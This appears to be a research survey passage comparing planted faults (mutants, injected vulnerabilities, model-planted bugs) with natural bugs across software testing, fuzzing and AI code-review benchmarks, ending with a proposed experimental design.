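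### Mutants and real faults in software testing

In *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) compared mutants with real faults and with hand-planted faults. The real faults were 38 bugs from Space, a program of about 5,900 lines written for the European Space Agency. Ten people had planted the other faults in seven much smaller programs, trying to make them as realistic as possible. For each program, the researchers drew 5,000 random sets of 100 tests and measured the share of faults each set detected.

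On Space, the average set of tests detected 75% of the mutants and 77% of the real faults. On the seven small programs, it detected 90% to 99% of the mutants but 63% to 93% of the hand-planted faults. Andrews and colleagues concluded that mutants are about as hard to detect as real faults, and that hand-planted faults are harder to detect.

Much of this is due to how people chose the hand-planted faults. They discarded about 38% of their original faults because 350 or more tests detected them, and another 18% as too hard to detect. Andrews and colleagues point out that an experimenter could filter mutants the same way to get a set of hard ones.

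The result for real faults rests on a single program, Space. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) reports that other researchers repeated the experiment on Space with a different mutation tool and found only a weak correlation between detecting mutants and detecting real faults.

Just and colleagues ran a much larger study, with 230,000 mutants and 357 real faults from five Java programs. For each fault, the developers had added or strengthened a test that exposes it. The researchers compared the tests with and without this improvement. They called a fault coupled to mutants if the improved tests also detected at least one mutant that the unimproved tests had missed.

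By this standard, 73% of the real faults were coupled to mutants. This is partly because a new test may run code that no earlier test ran, and so detect many of the mutants there. Improved tests detected additional mutants in 94% of cases when they ran new code (28 on average) and in 59% of cases when they did not (two on average).

The researchers examined the 95 uncoupled faults by hand. Better mutation rules could have imitated 32 of them, for example by swapping two arguments of the same type. They could not think of a suitable rule for the other 63, which were about 17% of all the faults. In 37 of these, the programmer had used a wrong or incomplete algorithm, and in seven the program contained code that should not have been there. One of the others was the condition `if (u * v == 0)`, meant to check whether either number is zero. The product of two large numbers can overflow to zero,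 so the correct version checks each number separately. A test made only of mutants would contain few errors like these, even if the experimenter planted many mutants.

Later studies both support and qualify this result. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021), which analyses almost 15 million mutants, provides evidence that mutants are coupled with real, high-priority faults. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults* uses a stricter scale that considers how many tests fail and why. By this measure, only 10% of 32,002 mutants were strongly coupled to any of 144 real faults, and about half of the faults had at least one strongly coupled mutant. A mutant chosen at random is therefore unlikely to behave like any particular real fault. The evidence also comes mostly from conventional software. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*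 (2025) points out that nobody had systematically checked whether mutants represent real faults in deep-learning programs.

### Injected vulnerabilities

Security researchers have had a similar dispute about bugs planted to test fuzzers. In 2016, Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues presented *LAVA*, a system that automatically plants large numbers of memory errors. LAVA runs a program on an ordinary input and looks for input bytes that the program reads but barely uses. It then adds code that causes an invalid memory access when four of those bytes have one particular value. LAVA also gives the experimenter an input that triggers each bug. A fuzzer that picks the four bytes at random has about one chance in 4.3 billion of triggering the bug on each try.

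LAVA's bugs were artificially hard to find because they depended on comparisons with fixed values. Developers soon built fuzzers that could solve these comparisons and found nearly all the bugs in LAVA's best-known test set. That was real progress, but it is weak evidence of how well the fuzzers find bugs that don't depend on such a comparison.

In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2021), Bundt, Fasano and colleagues, including some of LAVA's creators, ran eight fuzzers on 20 programs with injected bugs, using more than 80 years of processor time. No fuzzer found any of the programs' 50 known natural bugs. Improvements to the injection systems had made the newer injected bugs harder to find, but they were still much easier to find than the natural ones. The researchers suggest that this is because the injected bugs are much closer to the paths through the program that fuzzers usually explore.

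Injected vulnerabilities can be hard to find. Fuzzers triggered very few of the FixReverter bugs individually, though some of the others may be impossible to trigger.

### Natural bugs and mutants in the same hardware designs

Comparisons between programs can mislead because one program may be harder to review than another. *RTLReviewBench* avoids this problem by putting natural bugs and mutants into the same hardware designs. Each design is a short piece of Verilog, a language for describing circuits, with a written specification. A model sees the specification and one version of the design and has to say, without running anything, whether the design matches the specification.

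The main test has 114 designs, each in a correct and a faulty version. In 97 of them, the faulty version is a failed attempt by a language model to write the design from its specification, so the bug is natural. Engineers planted the other 17 bugs by hand. For 42 of the 97 designs, the researchers also had a mutant, made by changing a single operation in the correct version. Twelve models reviewed all of these, which gives 504 reviews of each sort:

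| | With natural bugs | With mutants |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty designs accepted | 28 of 504 (5.6%) | 9 of 504 (1.8%) |
| Correct designs rejected | 22.0% | 20.6% |

Both comparisons used the same correct designs, so the second row mainly shows that the models were about equally inclined to reject designs both times. They missed natural bugs three times as often as mutants. The researchers suggest this is because a mutant changes one visible element of otherwise correct code, while a model's own bug sits in code the model generated to look right.

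One weak model, Llama 3.3 70B, accounts for nine of the 28 misses on natural bugs and four of the nine misses on mutants. The other models still missed 4.1% of the natural bugs and 1.1% of the mutants, so the difference doesn't depend on that model. But the 504 reviews cover only 42 different natural bugs, and a few hard ones could account for many of the misses. The published significance test treats the reviews as independent, so it probably overstates how certain the result is. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant for any single model after correction for the number of comparisons.

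The miss rate also depended on the kind of mutant. In the full set of 50 mutants, six of the ten misses involved mutants that swapped the two outcomes of a condition. Models missed these mutants 5.0% of the time and all others 0.8% of the time. An experimenter who had planted only this kind of mutant might have concluded that mutants are as hard to find as natural bugs.

The same results roughly test whether the coupling effect holds for reviewers. Six of the models caught all 42 mutants but missed 11 of the 252 natural bugs they reviewed on those designs, or about 4%. Even taken at face value, a perfect score on 42 mutants rules out only miss rates above about 7%, so it is compatible with these misses.

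### Supposed bugs that weren't bugs

The researchers originally had 120 pairs of designs, and the supposedly faulty version in each pair had failed a simulation. Six of these versions turned out to be functionally equivalent to the correct ones. Three of the six had failed because they contained an explicit time delay, which made the simulated output arrive too late for the check. The other three had failed because of how the simulator handles the first moment of a run.

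The models called these six designs correct in 59 of 72 reviews. Until the researchers removed the designs, those 59 verdicts counted as missed bugs and made up half of the total of 118. All twelve models had accepted one of the designs and been marked wrong. The effect was even larger for bugs made by a specially trained generator. Most models seemed to miss 30% to 50% of these, but once the faulty entries were removed, nine of the twelve missed none.

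An execution check had confirmed every one of these "bugs", so a failed test does not prove that a natural error is real. This problem is worse with natural errors than planted ones, because nobody knows in advance what is wrong. Hard items especially need checking by hand, because the answer key may be mistaken when every good reviewer gets an item "wrong".

### Catching a bug for the wrong reason

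On the 114 designs, eleven of the twelve models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct designs. A reviewer that rejects most designs will catch most bugs even if it notices none of them, so low miss rates may be poor evidence of how hard the bugs were to find.

The researchers checked whether the explanation given with each of the 1,309 correct detections identified the real defect. Two models judged each explanation, a third settled disagreements, and a person checked every explanation that the models had classed as false. Overall, 94% of the explanations were right. Llama 3.3 70B, however, called 74% of the faulty designs faulty but gave the right reason for only 41%. In one case, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 rejected a design whose reset was wrong, but they objected to a legal construct and never mentioned the reset.

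The order in which a model answers also affected what it missed. By default, models gave a verdict first and then a reason. When GPT-4.1 had to trace the design step by step before giving its verdict, it rejected 19% of correct designs, down from 59%. Its miss rate rose from 1.8% to 8.8%, which suggests it had been catching some bugs only because it rejected so many designs.

The audit covered the main set of 114 designs but not the mutants, so the comparison between natural bugs and mutants is based only on the models' verdicts, not their reasons. If models gave wrong reasons more often for natural bugs than for mutants, the true difference in difficulty would be larger than the published one.

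### Bugs made by accident

The natural bugs in these hardware designs came from models that had tried to write correct code. *BugPilot* compares similar accidental bugs, made by an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 while it added features to large Python projects, with bugs the agent planted on instruction. The researchers gave other agents a description of each bug and measured how often those agents repaired it. The table also includes the SWE-smith bugs and bugs that researchers created by undoing human developers' changes (the R2E-Gym collection).

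| Source of the bugs | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Files changed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undone human changes | 63.5% | 32.8% | 68.7% | 2.6 |
| SWE-smith | 65.9% | 29.4% | 77.5% | 1.2 |
| Agent told to plant a bug | 54.6% | 13.4% | 67.8% | 1.3 |
| Agent told to add a feature | 41.4% | 18.5% | 53.4% | 4.2 |

The accidental bugs were hardest for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. The paper describes them as hardest for all three models, but GPT-4o repaired more of the accidental bugs than of the deliberate ones.

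The size of the changes may explain much of the difference. The changes that introduced accidental bugs were about ten times as long as those that introduced deliberate bugs, because they contained whole new features. Agents therefore had far more code to search, and a repair often had to make the new feature work with the rest of the code. The deliberate bugs are also closer in size to the real issues in SWE-bench Verified, where the average change is about as short. The experiment measured whether agents repaired the bugs, and an agent that finds a bug may still fail to fix it.

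The models repaired deliberate bugs no more often than bugs made by undoing human changes, so the results don't clearly support the researchers' view that deliberate bugs are far simpler than real ones. The instructions help explain this, because they required the agent to plant bugs that nobody could reliably find by reading the code and that would take a debugger to diagnose. An agent with different instructions might have planted much easier bugs.

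A language model sorted the bugs into kinds. The accidental bugs were spread most evenly across the kinds, and their distribution was closest to that of the human collections. SWE-smith had an excess of faulty logic and conditions. Most of the deliberate bugs involved mistakes in tracking a program's state, or data that one part of the program changed while another was still using it. But the instructions had suggested several bugs of this sort, such as lists that several objects share by mistake. The narrow range may therefore reflect those examples as much as any general weakness of deliberate planting.

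Accidental bugs had a small advantage as training material, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers first trained a model with 32 billion parameters on 5,600 successful repairs, and it then resolved 49.9% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. They then added 1,200 repairs, all of one kind of bug. Accidental bugs raised the result to 51.9%, undone human changes to 50.7% and SWE-smith bugs to 50.5%, while deliberate bugs left it unchanged. The gap between accidental bugs and undone human changes is about six of the 500 issues. In a smaller model, the same extra training on accidental bugs lowered the result from 41.1% to 40.4%.

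### Copying a real population

Another way to get natural-looking errors is to measure a collection of real errors and plant ones that match. Eslamloo and Roy (2026) did this in *RXSynth* for Java runtime exceptions, errors that can stop a running program. They started with 3,202 bugs from four public collections. Only 170 pairs of faulty and repaired code met their requirements, mainly that an exception of the right kind caused the failure and that the repair was within a single method (Java's term for a function).

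At first they asked a model for new pairs of faulty and repaired methods without showing it any real ones. About 86% of a sample were valid, but the methods were shorter and simpler than real ones. For one type of exception, only 36% were valid, because the model often got the pair backwards and introduced the exception in the "repaired" version.

They then showed the model one or two real pairs at a time, marked the lines that the developer had changed, and asked for a new pair of similar size with the same kind of mistake. They chose Claude Opus 4.7 for this because, of six candidates, its output came closest to real code on six measures of structure. The final collection has 4,275 pairs, and running the code confirmed the intended bug and repair in 84.2% of a sample of 500.

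The first attempt had about as many valid pairs as the second but matched real code less well, so a planted error can be valid without closely resembling real errors. The match is also limited because the model tended to shorten methods of more than about 20 statements. Eslamloo and Roy therefore left the 13 largest real pairs out of their main comparison. Errors that are hard to find because they are in long code are probably underrepresented. All 4,275 pairs also derive from just 146 real bugs, so they are much less varied than 4,275 unrelated bugs would be.

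Matching the structure of the code doesn't guarantee that planted errors are as hard to find as natural ones, because a reviewer may rely on a clue that nobody measured. Eslamloo and Roy found that repairs in the real pairs usually add code, so a model that sees both versions can often pick the faulty one by choosing the shorter. That rule was right 84.7% of the time, while two models trained for the task scored 70.4% and 74.8%. On the 36 pairs in which the repair added nothing, the trained models did no better than chance, but GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were still right more than 94% of the time. A team that plants errors by deleting checks could create the same clue for any reviewer that sees the code before and after the change.

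### Whether the ranking carries over

Even if mutants are too easy to find, they might still be useful for ranking reviewers or tests correctly. Just and colleagues found good evidence of this for tests. They automatically generated about 35,000 sets of tests and looked at 194 real faults that some sets detected and others didn't. For 182 of these faults, the sets that detected the fault also detected significantly more mutants than the sets that missed it, even counting only mutants in code that both sets ran.

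The evidence is less favourable when mutants are used to choose between testing methods. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) compares eight ways of ordering tests so that failures appear early. It concludes that a method's relative performance on mutants may not match its performance on real faults, depending on the program. It also cites a similar study of four such methods, which concluded that mutants may not be an effective substitute for real faults.

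The hardware results don't clearly show whether AI reviewers that are better at finding mutants are also better at finding natural bugs. On the 42 shared designs, the twelve models rank almost identically by accuracy whether the bugs are natural or mutants (the published figures give a rank correlation of about 0.95). But half of each score comes from the same correct designs, and the models differ mostly in how many of those they reject. The ranking by missed bugs is much less clear. Every model except Llama missed at most one mutant, so the mutants could hardly separate them. Gemini 3.8 Flash missed one mutant and no natural bugs, while o4-mini missed no mutants and three natural bugs.

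In *BugPilot*, GPT-5 did best on all four collections, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 and then GPT-4o. As with Kwok and colleagues' database faults, this consistent ranking is weak evidence because the three models differ so much in strength. A company choosing between two good reviewers needs planted errors hard enough that both miss some.

### Why the results point in different directions

The hardware mutants were easier to find than natural bugs, but the bugs that OpenAI's contractors planted in code written by ChatGPT were harder to find than the natural bugs used for comparison. These results are compatible because the experimenters in each study used different criteria to select both planted and natural bugs. Nobody had filtered the mutants for difficulty, and the natural hardware bugs only had to make a simulation fail. OpenAI's contractors were supposed to keep bugs that a critic sometimes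 missed, and a person had already caught the natural bugs in OpenAI's comparison.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a reviewer catches 60 of 100 natural errors and 80 of 100 planted ones. A second reviewer finds 90% of the errors that the first one caught and 40% of those it missed, whether natural or planted.

| | Caught by the first reviewer | Missed by the first reviewer | Second reviewer's recall on all 100 |
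|---|---|---|---|
| Natural errors | 60 | 40 | 70% |
| Planted errors | 80 | 20 | 80% |

Across all the errors, the planted ones look easier to find than the natural ones, with a recall of 80% against 70%. But they look much harder, with a recall of 40% against 90%, if the experimenter compares the planted errors that the first reviewer missed with the natural ones it caught. Both results come from the same 200 errors and the same reviewer. Planted and natural errors are equally hard to find among those the first reviewer caught, and also among those it missed.

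Difficulty also depends on the reviewer. In Kwok and colleagues' tests, real incidents were easier than planted faults for GPT-5.6 Sol but much harder for DeepSeek V4 Flash. A claim that planted errors are easier or harder to find than natural ones is therefore meaningless unless the experimenter says how the planted errors were made and filtered, which natural errors they are compared with, and who is looking for them.

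### A test that would separate the causes

None of these studies varied the method of planting and the choice of natural errors separately. An experimenter could do so as follows:

1. Have models write code for many clearly specified tasks, and run thorough hidden tests on it. The failures supply natural errors that no reader had to notice first. Check by hand that each one is real.
2. Take a correct solution to each task and plant errors in separate copies, using every method under comparison, such as mechanical edits, a model's bugs and a person's bugs.
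3. Give all the faulty versions to the same first reviewer and record which errors it catches. Keep both the caught and the missed ones.
4. Give the faulty and correct versions to the reviewers under test, one version per session. Count an error as found only if the reviewer describes it correctly.
5. Compare planted and natural errors separately among those the first reviewer caught and those it missed.

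A difference between planted and natural errors within one of these groups would then come from the errors themselves, and a difference between the groups would show the effect of selection. The experimenter should also record each error's kind and the size of the change, to check whether planted errors are easier to find only because they are smaller or because some kinds are missing.

Such a test would have to be large. If a reviewer misses 5.6% of natural errors and 1.8% of planted ones, as the twelve models did on average in *RTLReviewBench*, an experimenter needs nearly 400 different errors of each sort for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Fewer would be needed if the errors were harder, because each error provides more information when the reviewer misses more of them. The hidden tests would also miss any misunderstanding that their author shared.
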